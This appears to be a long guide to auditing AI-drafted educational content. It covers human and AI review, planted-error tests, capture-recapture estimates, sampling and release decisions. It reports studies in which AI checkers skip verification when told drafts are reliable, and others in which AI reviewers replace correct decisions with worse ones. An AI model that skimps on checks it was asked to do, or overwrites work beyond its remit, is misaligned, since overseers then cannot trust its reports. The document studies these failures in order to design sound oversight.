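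Two teachers can catch more errors in a handout than one if they check it separately and either can stop it. If each misses half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only a quarter. In practice the gain will be smaller, because teachers who share the same training, deadline and instructions will often miss the same errors. It may help to give them different jobs, with one checking the facts against the textbook and the other looking up the reading list. Adding a second reader can also lead to more missed errors if each teacher relaxes because the other is checking.

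#### Limiting workload and allowing more time

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 analysis of aviation, medical and military studies found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental strain, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Direct tests of whether more time helps are less encouraging. Forcing people to search more slowly was one of the measures that failed in Wolfe's experiments. In the tumour-cell study, experts under time pressure accepted wrong advice about as often as those without it (roughly 7% of the time), though their estimates were less accurate.

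Despite these results, four minutes may still not be enough for a two-page handout, because a teacher has to find the textbook and look up each fact, whereas the people in these experiments had everything they needed on the screen. Extra time probably helps only if she uses it to check the draft against another source. None of these studies tested a limit on how many drafts a person reviews in a day, but the link between mind wandering and missed targets is a reason to try shorter sessions.

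### Where experiments and field data disagree

Most of the field studies, unlike the experiments, didn't measure how many errors reviewers missed. The tutors and the Indian curators approved AI drafts at high rates, which looks reassuring, but nobody counted the errors they overlooked. Those rates therefore don't contradict the experiments' finding that people miss many planted errors.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, challenges the laboratory findings more seriously. Some of the doctors saw patients who had first talked to a medical chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors who worked without the chatbot. The researchers interpret this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. It's also possible that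 doctors ignored the chatbot, or that they would have reached the same conclusions without it. The comparison doesn't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

Reviewers did well where researchers have measured errors before and after human review. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence odd, and if the checkers had heard or dictated the original words, they could also compare the draft with them. Reviewers have neither advantage when a draft states an invented fact in a fluent sentence.

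Experts generally catch more errors than crowd workers when they know the material, have the source at hand and have a good reason to care, but even experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. The detection rate depends so much on the task, the reviewer and the errors that an organisation can't reasonably adopt 44%, or any other published figure, as its own.

### Do the older findings apply to current models?

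Most of these results are about people, whose attention hasn't changed since the experiments, but the models have changed a great deal. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the tutors supervised a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks and might well solve the brand problem from the files alone. The 19-point loss therefore doesn't predict how an organisation would do with a current model, though its staff may still find it hard to tell which tasks the model does badly.

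With better models, fewer errors reach the reviewer, but she may pay less attention after a long run of good drafts, as the radiologists may have done after ten correct suggestions. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Of the experiments described here, the one with the teaching videos comes closest to testing review with a recent model, but it tested 12 people on scores instead of text. A better experiment would give working teachers or editors their usual deadline and full drafts from a current model, with known errors at a realistic rate. It would compare reviewers who have the sources with reviewers who don't, and count the errors each group misses.

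## Using AI systems to check AI drafts

A second AI system can read every draft an organisation produces, often for less than a dollar each, without lapses in attention. This appeals to a school district whose teachers have four minutes per handout. For an audit, though, the system counts as a checker, not a reviewer, and automated review doesn't count as human review under the European Commission's guidelines either. Most tests of AI checkers used scientific papers, so the results apply only loosely to handouts.

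### How an automated check works

A thorough check of the volcano handout would go roughly like this:

1. The checker picks out claims it can test, such as the date of an eruption or the title of a recommended book.
2. It opens the textbook, searches a library catalogue or redoes a calculation to find evidence on each claim.
3. It flags the claims that don't match the evidence and quotes the passage that contradicts them.
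4. Another model rereads the flags and removes those that look mistaken.
5. A teacher decides what to do about the rest.

A simpler checker skips the second step and relies on what the model learned in training. It can detect that a handout gives two dates for the same eruption, but not that a clinical note has halved a dose.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve checkers on them. One was their own system, Skepthical, which has to open the cited paper before it judges a claim. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted citation errors. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent given the same instructions, found 26.7%. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical also combined models from three companies, so the lookups may not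 explain the whole difference. In machine learning, Skepthical had no advantage, probably because the models' training already covered that literature well.

Lookups should therefore matter most for material a model doesn't know, such as the district's own textbook. An auditor should check the log for the sources the system opened. The log should also list the claims the system tested, because when Skepthical missed a citation error, it was usually because it had never selected the claim for checking.

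### How many errors the checkers find

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, while the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to show differences between the systems and had to be replaced, so the score of 71 depends partly on how hard the replacements were.

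*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with papers from eight fields. The best system, which also used GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors.

Weaker models do far worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to an AI conference. Each manuscript still contained the evidence that exposed the error. The errors were of three types:

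- **Numbers and statistics:** for example, the abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up and the results reported 2.25.
- **Logic and trends:** for example, the text stated that accuracy fell while the tables showed it rising.
- **Figures:** the text described a figure wrongly.

The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check numbers and figures. Given only the text and no such instruction, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the altered numbers, while Qwen found 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model found any of the reversed trends.

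Both models found fewer errors when they also received the figures. Half of the reviews they wrote without the figures described the figures anyway. If a checker reports that the volcano diagram is correct, the district should confirm that the checker received the diagram.

The instructions can matter as much as the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code for a referee report in one sentence, it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it found 61.0%. An auditor who is told that "AI checks everything" should therefore ask for the model's name and the exact instructions it was given.

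#### Omissions

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. One paper, for instance, was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that omissions were the hardest type of error for both people and models to detect. The models it tested detected 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions.

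An automated check is therefore weak on the same errors that a teacher misses if she reads only the draft. The district could have the checker compare each draft with a list of what the handout must contain, but this may not be enough. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at spotting deleted passages even when they had the original text.

#### False alarms

Litvak didn't measure false positives, which are flags on things that aren't wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments may be about real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. A person would still have to read about 51 comments per paper.

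In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how often an AI checker's flags were right. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers on AI, then had it recheck its own list and remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They chose those 60 from papers with at least one potentially serious flag, so the precision may differ for the rest. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

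Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or misread PDFs. In one case, the software lost a square root sign, so the checker flagged the formula as wrong. The checker also proposed corrections for 207 of the confirmed mistakes, but 50 of these corrections were inadequate. A person should therefore approve each correction as well as each flag.

| Test | Material | Errors found by a single system | False alarms |
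|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 30–71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers from eight fields | 12–72% | Not measured on these papers |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 papers in two fields | 1–71% in astrophysics, 2–81% in machine learning | Under 10% of flags for most systems |
| Alharbi | 55 AI manuscripts | 12% on average, 22% with cross-checking instructions | Not measured |
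| Bianchi and colleagues | 15 altered copies of 5 AI papers | 60% | 17% of flags, on other papers |

### When the checker shares the drafter's blind spots

Suppose many websites give the same wrong date for an eruption. A model trained on them may put that date in a handout, and a checker trained on them may accept it. Two systems have correlated errors when they make the same mistakes more often than chance would explain.

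*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from a different company therefore helps, but probably less than one would expect.

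The problem is worst when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. Every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own rather than another model's, even after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) likewise found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct in text from elsewhere.

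Asking the same model again doesn't solve this. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem from scratch, it repeated the error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79% of cases. Having the model examine one detail that would show whether the answer was right helped more. For a handout, this might mean asking the checker which year page 40 of the textbook gives for the eruption, instead of whether the handout is accurate.

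Even if a checker doesn't share the drafting model's errors, it can miss more of them when the drafting model is more capable. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested one checker on drafts from different models. It missed a larger share of the more capable models' errors because those errors were subtler. *Variation in Verification* (2025) explains that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while a strong model's mistake tends to fit with the surrounding text. The district should therefore retest the checker if it upgrades the model that writes its handouts.

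### What different checkers add

Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best single system. The general-purpose models caught 91 of these, and the two commercial tools added the other two. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Pooling also helped in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where six models together caught 83.3% of errors.

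It's less clear whether the gain comes from using a different model or just a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two checks by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one check by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two checks by the other company's model found nearly as many as the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance.

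Pooling comments from several AI systems also gives reviewers more to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's results table made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Even if half were duplicates, reading the rest at one minute each would take a person about three hours per paper. A district with little reviewing time might do better with two AI checkers that do different jobs, such as one that looks up the reading list and one that compares dates with the textbook.

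### When the checker trusts the drafter

*Counting the Bandages* tested an AI checker on one-page briefs with nine financial figures each. The checker could look up every figure in the companies' filings. It was told that a lookup would take three minutes and a missed error would lose ten hours. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure.

When the checker had the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When its instructions falsely gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, or about three quarters of the briefs that had one. In 29 of 40 cases it looked up nothing. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so the false rate made it check less without making it worse at checking.

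A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the checker noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment tested only one model, which was arguably following its instructions sensibly. At an error rate of 3%, nine lookups would take 27 minutes, while skipping them would lose 18 minutes on average. The practical lesson is to leave claims about the drafter's reliability out of the checker's instructions and to require a lookup for every important figure.

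### Before, after or in place of the reviewer

Bianchi and colleagues favour running the automated check first. The software flags possible factual errors, and people then decide which are real and spend the rest of their time on matters of judgement. This suits an organisation with few reviewers, because the drafter can fix obvious mistakes before a teacher opens the file. But the teacher may concentrate on the flagged lines and miss a safety warning that the draft left out. She will also see fewer errors, which may make her miss a larger share of those that remain.

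If the teacher reads first, the checker's flags can't influence her, and the checker may still find some of what she missed, because people and AI systems seem to notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers and AI systems commented mostly on different paragraphs of the same papers, and that people made 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty. But a teacher who knows that a check will follow may read less carefully, and somebody needs time to deal with the late flags. A checker that runs after sign-off should only flag problems, because a substantive change by an AI system at that point would void the EU's labelling exception.

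The best argument for replacing human reviewers with an AI checker is that much content currently has no reviewer. Nobody checks the district's automatic quiz, so a checker that finds 60% of its errors would be a clear improvement. Some drafts may also be good enough to need no review. The model that drafted the briefs for *Counting the Bandages* made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate on that task below about 2% with 95% confidence. But someone had to check all 140 briefs to establish that, and the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be on a different task, such as writing volcano handouts.

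Replacing a human reviewer with an AI checker is much riskier where an error could injure someone, because AI checkers miss omissions and may share the drafter's mistakes. A checker that can overwrite the draft may also make it worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) set in advance which proposed decisions on artificial policy problems were correct, then had two small models review them. When the models' recommendations took effect automatically, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with worse ones. In a follow-up test that gave the models an explicit option to leave a decision alone, one kept all 48 correct decisions and the other replaced all 48.

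None of these studies tested, with human reviewers, whether the AI check should come before or after the human reading. A reasonable compromise is to run the check early but hide its flags until the teacher has finished reading. The flags then can't influence her reading, and she can deal with them while the handout is still open. For low-risk material that nobody has time to read, an automated check alone is better than no check, as long as the district records that no person reviewed it.

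### What a "passed" mark can do

The checker will return many handouts without a flag, and the software may mark them "passed". Automation bias is a good reason to expect a teacher who sees that mark to check less. *Counting the Bandages* also supports this expectation, but only indirectly, because its checker was an AI system rather than a person.

Suppose a set of handouts has 100 errors, and a teacher working alone finds 60 and misses 40. The district adds a checker that finds 70 errors, and the teacher, reassured by the mark, now finds only 20% of the remaining 30. That leaves 24 errors, fewer than before. If the checker found only 30 errors, 56 would remain, more than when the teacher worked alone. If the teacher's detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, the checker has to find half of the errors to keep the number missed at 40.

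The mark also doesn't distinguish claims the checker confirmed from claims it never tested. A short report would be more useful to the teacher: "The checker compared 11 dates with the textbook. It did not check the diagram or look for missing safety warnings." She would then know where to spend her four minutes.

An auditor can look for the effect in the review records. If teachers spent an average of six minutes on a handout before the district introduced the mark and spend one minute now, they are probably relying on it. A fall in the number of corrections would be harder to interpret, because the checker may have caught those errors first.

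## Measuring how many errors get past review

An organisation can estimate how many of its released items contain an error from three numbers: the share of drafts with an error (q), the coverage (c) and the detection rate (d). Review removes c × d of the errors, so:

share of items released with an error = q(1 − cd)

Suppose that 10% of the pages in the district's 200-page science booklet, or 20 pages, have an error in the draft.

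| Situation | Draft error rate | Coverage | Detection rate | Faulty pages released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 70% | 8.8 |
| Teachers review every page | 10% | 100% | 70% | 6.0 |
| Teachers find more errors | 10% | 80% | 90% | 5.6 |
| The AI system makes half as many errors | 5% | 80% | 70% | 4.4 |

Coverage sets a floor. If nobody reads 40 of the pages, even a perfect reviewer leaves about four faulty ones.

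The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Errors are equally common on reviewed and unreviewed pages.** If 10 of the 20 faulty pages are among the 40 that nobody reads, 13 get through instead of 8.8.
- **A faulty page has only one error.** A teacher who has a 70% chance of catching each error has only a 49% chance of catching both errors on a page with two.
- **Corrections add no new errors, and nobody changes a page after review.**
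- **Changing one of the three numbers leaves the others alone.** This is probably the weakest assumption. If a teacher has to cover all 200 pages in the time she had for 160, and her detection rate drops from 70% to 56%, 8.8 faulty pages still get through. Better drafts may also make her less alert. If her detection rate falls to 50%, halving the draft error rate leaves 6.0 faulty pages rather than 4.4.

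Review records can show coverage, and thoroughly rechecking a random sample of drafts can give a rough estimate of the draft error rate. Measuring the detection rate requires a separate test.

### Planting errors

An auditor can measure a reviewer's detection rate by putting known errors, called seeded errors, into drafts before the reviewer gets them. If the auditor seeds 20 errors and the teacher reviewing the drafts finds 14, her detection rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to roughly ten points either side would take about 80 seeded errors.

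The teacher also finds seven errors that the auditor didn't plant. If she catches real errors at the same rate, those seven are 70% of the total, so there were about 10 and three remain. The general formula is:

real errors in total = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

The estimated total is 7 × 20 ÷ 14 = 10 errors, which leaves roughly three after the seven already found. Across the confidence interval, the total ranges from about 8 to about 15, so between one and eight errors could remain. The uncertainty is wider still, because this range doesn't allow for luck in finding the seven.

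The US National Bureau of Standards included the formula in a guide to software testing and credited it to a 1972 paper by Harlan Mills. Mills also had a formula for when a tester finds every planted error. If the teacher found all 20 planted errors and no real ones, it would give 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%, confidence that the draft had no real errors. Both formulas work only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find.

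In 1970, the programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs, mainly to motivate programmers. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, which showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. Many airports now do something similar by inserting pre-recorded X-ray images of guns and bombs into images of passengers' luggage.

#### Making the errors realistic

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 of these projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, because the image looked artificial or because no terrorist would put a weapon there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto bags.

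Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rates suitable for comparing screeners, since those who detect more projected threats also do better on a certification test. Similarly, a school district could trust the comparison between teachers with and without a textbook more than the 70% figure itself.

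Obvious errors make a reviewer look better than she is. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI checkers, nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The catch rate also varies with the kind of error. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error.

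The best models for planted errors are probably mistakes that the same AI system has made before, in the same proportions. Alharbi offers further patterns, such as strengthening a claim beyond its evidence, or reversing one statement while leaving the passages that contradict it. For a volcano handout, the set might include these:

| Kind of error | Correct draft | Draft with planted error | What the reviewer needs |
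|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Krakatoa erupted in 1883 | Krakatoa erupted in 1888 | Textbook |
| Overstated claim | Ash can damage aircraft engines | Ash always stops aircraft engines | Knowledge of the subject |
| Reversed statement | Runny lava forms gentle slopes | Runny lava forms steep slopes | Attention to the diagram beside it |
| Invented source | A real book | A plausible title by the same author | Library catalogue |
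| Omission | A paragraph on predicting eruptions | No such paragraph | List of required topics |

The auditor should also plant errors sparingly. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so 20 errors in a ten-page draft would probably make the teacher look better at catching errors than she usually is. At one planted error per ten pages, a test with 20 errors needs 200 pages, which may take several weeks.

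#### Getting consent

Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when or where. The district could announce that some drafts this term will contain planted errors, explain who will see the results and let teachers object beforehand. The announcement will probably make teachers more careful for a while, so the first results may understate how many errors normally get past review. Announcing the test is still worthwhile, because a teacher who discovers a secret test may stop trusting the drafts, the auditor or both.

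It is best to report results for the whole process rather than for each teacher. Twenty errors are far too few to judge one person, and a low score may only mean that she had four minutes per handout. Airports do use individual scores, and under EU rules many require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before resuming work. But a busy screener sees far more projected threats than a teacher will see planted errors.

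#### Removing the errors before release

A projected gun exists only on a screen, while a planted date is in a file that somebody could publish. The test therefore needs its own safeguards:

1. The auditor works on a copy and keeps the correct original.
2. The auditor lists the place, the correct wording and the planted wording of every error where the reviewer can't see the list.
3. The IT department blocks the copy from publication and from any software that reads drafts automatically. A platform that makes quizzes from uploaded texts could otherwise pass a planted error on to pupils.
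4. After the review, the auditor transfers the reviewer's genuine corrections to the original.
5. A second person compares the final text with the list and confirms that none of the planted errors remain, before anyone signs off.

Even with these steps, nobody should plant a wrong dose or a wrong quantity of acid in a draft that is due for release. The auditor can test whether reviewers catch such errors by planting them in an old handout that the district will never publish again.

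### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same draft separately can provide an estimate without planted errors. Suppose a biology teacher finds 12 errors and a chemistry teacher finds 10, with eight in common. The biology teacher found eight of the chemistry teacher's 10, so she seems to catch about 80% of errors. Her 12 are then 80% of the total, which makes 15:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

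Together they found 14 different errors, so about one remains.

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. The mathematician George Pólya proposed it for proofreaders in 1975, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its first use in software inspection to 1992.

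With small counts, a corrected version by the statistician Douglas Chapman works better. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end: 13 × 11 ÷ 9 − 1 = 14.9. The standard formula for its variance, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out in a worked example, gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 17. The teachers have already found 14 errors, so if they work independently, between zero and three remain.

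*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that Pólya's estimate becomes accurate for texts with enough errors if the two readers are independent. At these teachers' detection rates, a text needs about 10,000 errors, far more than a short draft contains, before the proof guarantees an estimate within 20% of the true count with 95% probability. The estimate is usually much closer than the proof guarantees, but 15 is still approximate.

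#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

Suppose the draft has ten more errors that neither teacher can see, because both checked it against the same outdated textbook. The true total is 25, but the counts are still 12, 10 and 8, so the estimate is still 15. The teachers think one error remains when there are 11.

The same problem arises when all the errors are visible but some are harder to find than others. Both teachers find mostly the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate.

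In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated two inspectors reviewing documents with 30 errors each. In one scenario, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy errors and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Together they would find about 12 errors, and Chapman's estimate of the total was typically 14, so they would expect two more errors when about 18 remained. When all 30 errors were easy, the typical estimate was correct.

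Tests outside simulations have produced similar results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) concluded that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They improved the estimate with a correction based on experience.

AI checkers may be even less suitable as a pair. An estimate based on any two of the systems in Litvak's test would miss the seven errors that none of them found. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models judged how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one. By Kohli's measure, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Agreement between two AI checkers is therefore weak evidence that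 a draft has no other errors.

The bias can also go the other way. If one teacher checks facts and the other looks up references, their lists of errors will hardly overlap and the estimate will be much too high, though dividing the work like this may still be good for the handout.

An organisation should generally treat the two-reviewer figure as a minimum, but the figure can still help it decide whether to release a draft or review it again. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, an inspection finds 20 of 30 errors, and the organisation requires that 57% be found. An estimate of 24 total errors is 20% too low, but it leads to the same decision because 20 is more than 57% of both 24 and 30.

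### Sampling released items

An auditor can also randomly pick items that are already public from each route and check them thoroughly against sources. The results reflect everything that happened to the items, including bypasses and changes after sign-off, and the auditor doesn't need to estimate q, c or d.

If 60 random items have no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of 60 clean items is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean items gives approximately the same limit. To lower this limit to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 clean items. A single faulty item among the first 60 raises the limit from about 5% to just under 8%.

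The booklet has only 200 pages, fewer than the 300 the shortcut calls for, but checking a large part of a small collection gives a tighter limit on errors than the shortcut does. If the auditor checked 60 pages and found none faulty, they could be 95% confident that the booklet has at most eight faulty pages. To lower that limit to two pages, or 1%, they would have to check 126 pages and find none faulty.

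These limits hold only if the auditor catches every error in the sample. An auditor who catches half can claim only that the rate is below about 10% after 60 apparently clean items. False alarms cause a further problem when an AI system does the checking. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the formula:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

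Suppose the AI system flags 80% of faulty items and 2% of good ones. If the true error rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 2.8%. Above a true rate of about 9%, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the measured rate is too low. Having a person check every flagged item removes the false alarms, but somebody still has to estimate how many faulty items the system missed.

### How long a reviewer should check

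More checking finds more errors, but at some point another minute of checking is not worth the time it takes. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo models where that point lies, using search theory that the US Navy developed in the 1940s.

The reviewer checks a draft for V minutes. If it has an error, finding it takes k minutes on average, and the chance that she still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/k). Repairing an error takes R minutes. An escaped error costs H minutes, which someone else may have to spend. The expected total is:

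V + qR + q(H − R)e^(−V/k)

An extra minute of checking costs one minute and saves q(H − R)e^(−V/k) ÷ k minutes. The reviewer should stop when that saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives:

V = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = k ÷ (H − R)

Below the threshold q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and H = 600, so an error that gets past review wastes ten hours and q₀ is about 0.85%.

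| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Detection rate | Items released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the drafts' error rate, so cutting that rate from 10% to 1% saves as many minutes as cutting it from 100% to 10%. The share of items released with an error doesn't change until the drafts are good enough to need no checking, because the reviewer checks less as the drafts improve, and this offsets the whole improvement. A falling detection rate therefore isn't always a sign of carelessness.

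#### Trusting the drafts too much

Suppose 10% of drafts have an error, but the reviewer believes only 1% do. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5% of items go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Counting the repairs she no longer makes, she saves about 12 minutes per draft, so she looks more efficient to anyone who measures only time.

If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, she saves k × ln(m) minutes of it. The extra escaped errors cost k × (m − 1) minutes, after subtracting the repairs. The net loss is:

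k × (m − 1 − ln m)

A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten wastes 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who overestimates it by the same factor wastes only about seven. When in doubt, reviewers should therefore assume that drafts contain more errors than they seem to.

#### Do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error, that repairs are sound, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. In Lijo's simulations, if she instead stops at the first error, the share of items released with an error is no longer constant but falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the draft error rate rises from 2% to 30%. The logarithmic rule fails with two other curves for how fast people find errors. But in 11 of the 12 comparisons with those curves, over-trust made the work both faster and worse, and it never made the work slower or more accurate,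 so this result is more dependable than the formulas.

A more serious problem for content review is that, in the model, a reviewer who checks for long enough finds every error. A reviewer who has only the draft may never find an omission, however long she reads. If she can find at most 80% of errors, the model gives an escaped-error rate of about 2.85% for drafts with a 10% error rate and 1.25% for drafts with a 2% error rate, so better drafts do lead to better published work.

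The model also has the reviewer weigh all the harm from an error that gets past review, although pupils and other teachers usually bear most of it. If she treats that harm as equal to one lost hour instead of ten, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and she has no reason to check a set of drafts in which one in ten has an error. The district has to set the checking time because it can't rely on each teacher to choose the right amount.

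Nobody has tested the formulas on human reviewers. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer's average effort rose with the logarithm of the stated error rate, but in 96% of those reviews it looked up either everything or nothing. The formulas are therefore useful for comparing policies, but a district shouldn't use them to set a teacher's schedule to the minute.

### Release, release with conditions, or stop

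Whoever holds editorial responsibility should set an acceptable error rate for each kind of content before the results come in. Otherwise, they may choose a rate that lets them meet a tight deadline. The person who signs off then applies that limit. The auditor supplies the figures but shouldn't make the decision, because a later audit may have to examine it. The person who drafted the content shouldn't make it either.

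| Decision | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Even the high end of the estimate is within the limit, and there are no known serious errors | Publish, and keep sampling released items |
| Release with conditions | The estimate straddles the limit, and an error couldn't injure anyone | Publish only the reviewed parts, add a second reviewer or set a date for a recheck |
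| Stop | Even the low end is above the limit, an error could injure someone, or nobody reviewed the content | Hold the item until someone has fixed the problem and repeated the test |

Suppose the district accepts errors on 2% of the booklet's pages, which is four pages. If review covers 80% of the pages and catches between 46% and 88% of the faulty ones it covers, about 6 to 13 faulty pages would go out. Even six is over the limit, so the district should stop.

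Instead of scrapping the booklet, the district could hold back the 40 unreviewed pages and have a second teacher read the other 160. On average, 4.8 of those 160 pages still have errors after the first review. If the second teacher catches half of those errors, 2.4 faulty pages remain, or 1.5%. The district could then release the 160 pages with a date for a recheck. Pages with instructions for experiments need a stricter standard than an average error rate.

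The time it takes to deal with an escaped error also affects whether AI is worth using for drafting at all. Lijo calculates the break-even point by dividing the minutes saved per item by the increase in the share of items with an error. If AI saves 18 minutes per handout and adds three faulty handouts per hundred, it saves time overall only if dealing with a faulty one takes less than 600 minutes. For the consultants whom GPT-4 led to the wrong brand, the break-even point was only about 48 minutes.

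A good score on a public benchmark isn't enough for a manager who wants to stop reviewing because the drafts seem good enough. With an error threshold of 0.85%, the organisation would first need about 350 thoroughly checked drafts in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task.

### When to audit again

The results of an audit apply to the conditions under which the auditor measured them. Certain changes should therefore trigger a new test.

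| Change | What it may affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model or new instructions | Draft error rate and detection rate | Recheck of random drafts; planted-error test |
| New supplier | All three numbers | Map of that route; sample of its released items |
| Shorter deadline or fewer reviewers | Coverage and detection rate | Time calculation; planted-error test |
| New subject, language or format | Draft error rate and detection rate | Planted-error test with errors of that kind |
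| Serious escaped error | Possibly none, but an earlier estimate may be wrong | Trace of that item; sample from the same route |

Suppliers may update an AI model without the reviewers hearing about it. The organisation should record the model version with each draft and ask suppliers to report changes. Repeating the error measurement on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, would catch gradual changes that would not prompt a new measurement on their own.

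Somebody also needs the authority to order the new test. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never inspected anything a second time. At AT&T, teams skipped second inspections of some software even when they were recommended based on the data. A rule that a new model can't go live until a named person has seen the new test results would be harder to ignore than a recommendation.

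### Correcting or recalling an item

When an error has reached readers, the organisation should first consider what they might do because of it. If a handout gives a dangerous quantity of acid, the district should take it offline at once, phone the schools and collect the printed copies, even before it knows how the error happened. If a handout gives the wrong date for an eruption, the district should correct the file, add a dated note of what changed and message the teachers who downloaded the old version. It can leave a misplaced comma until the next edition.

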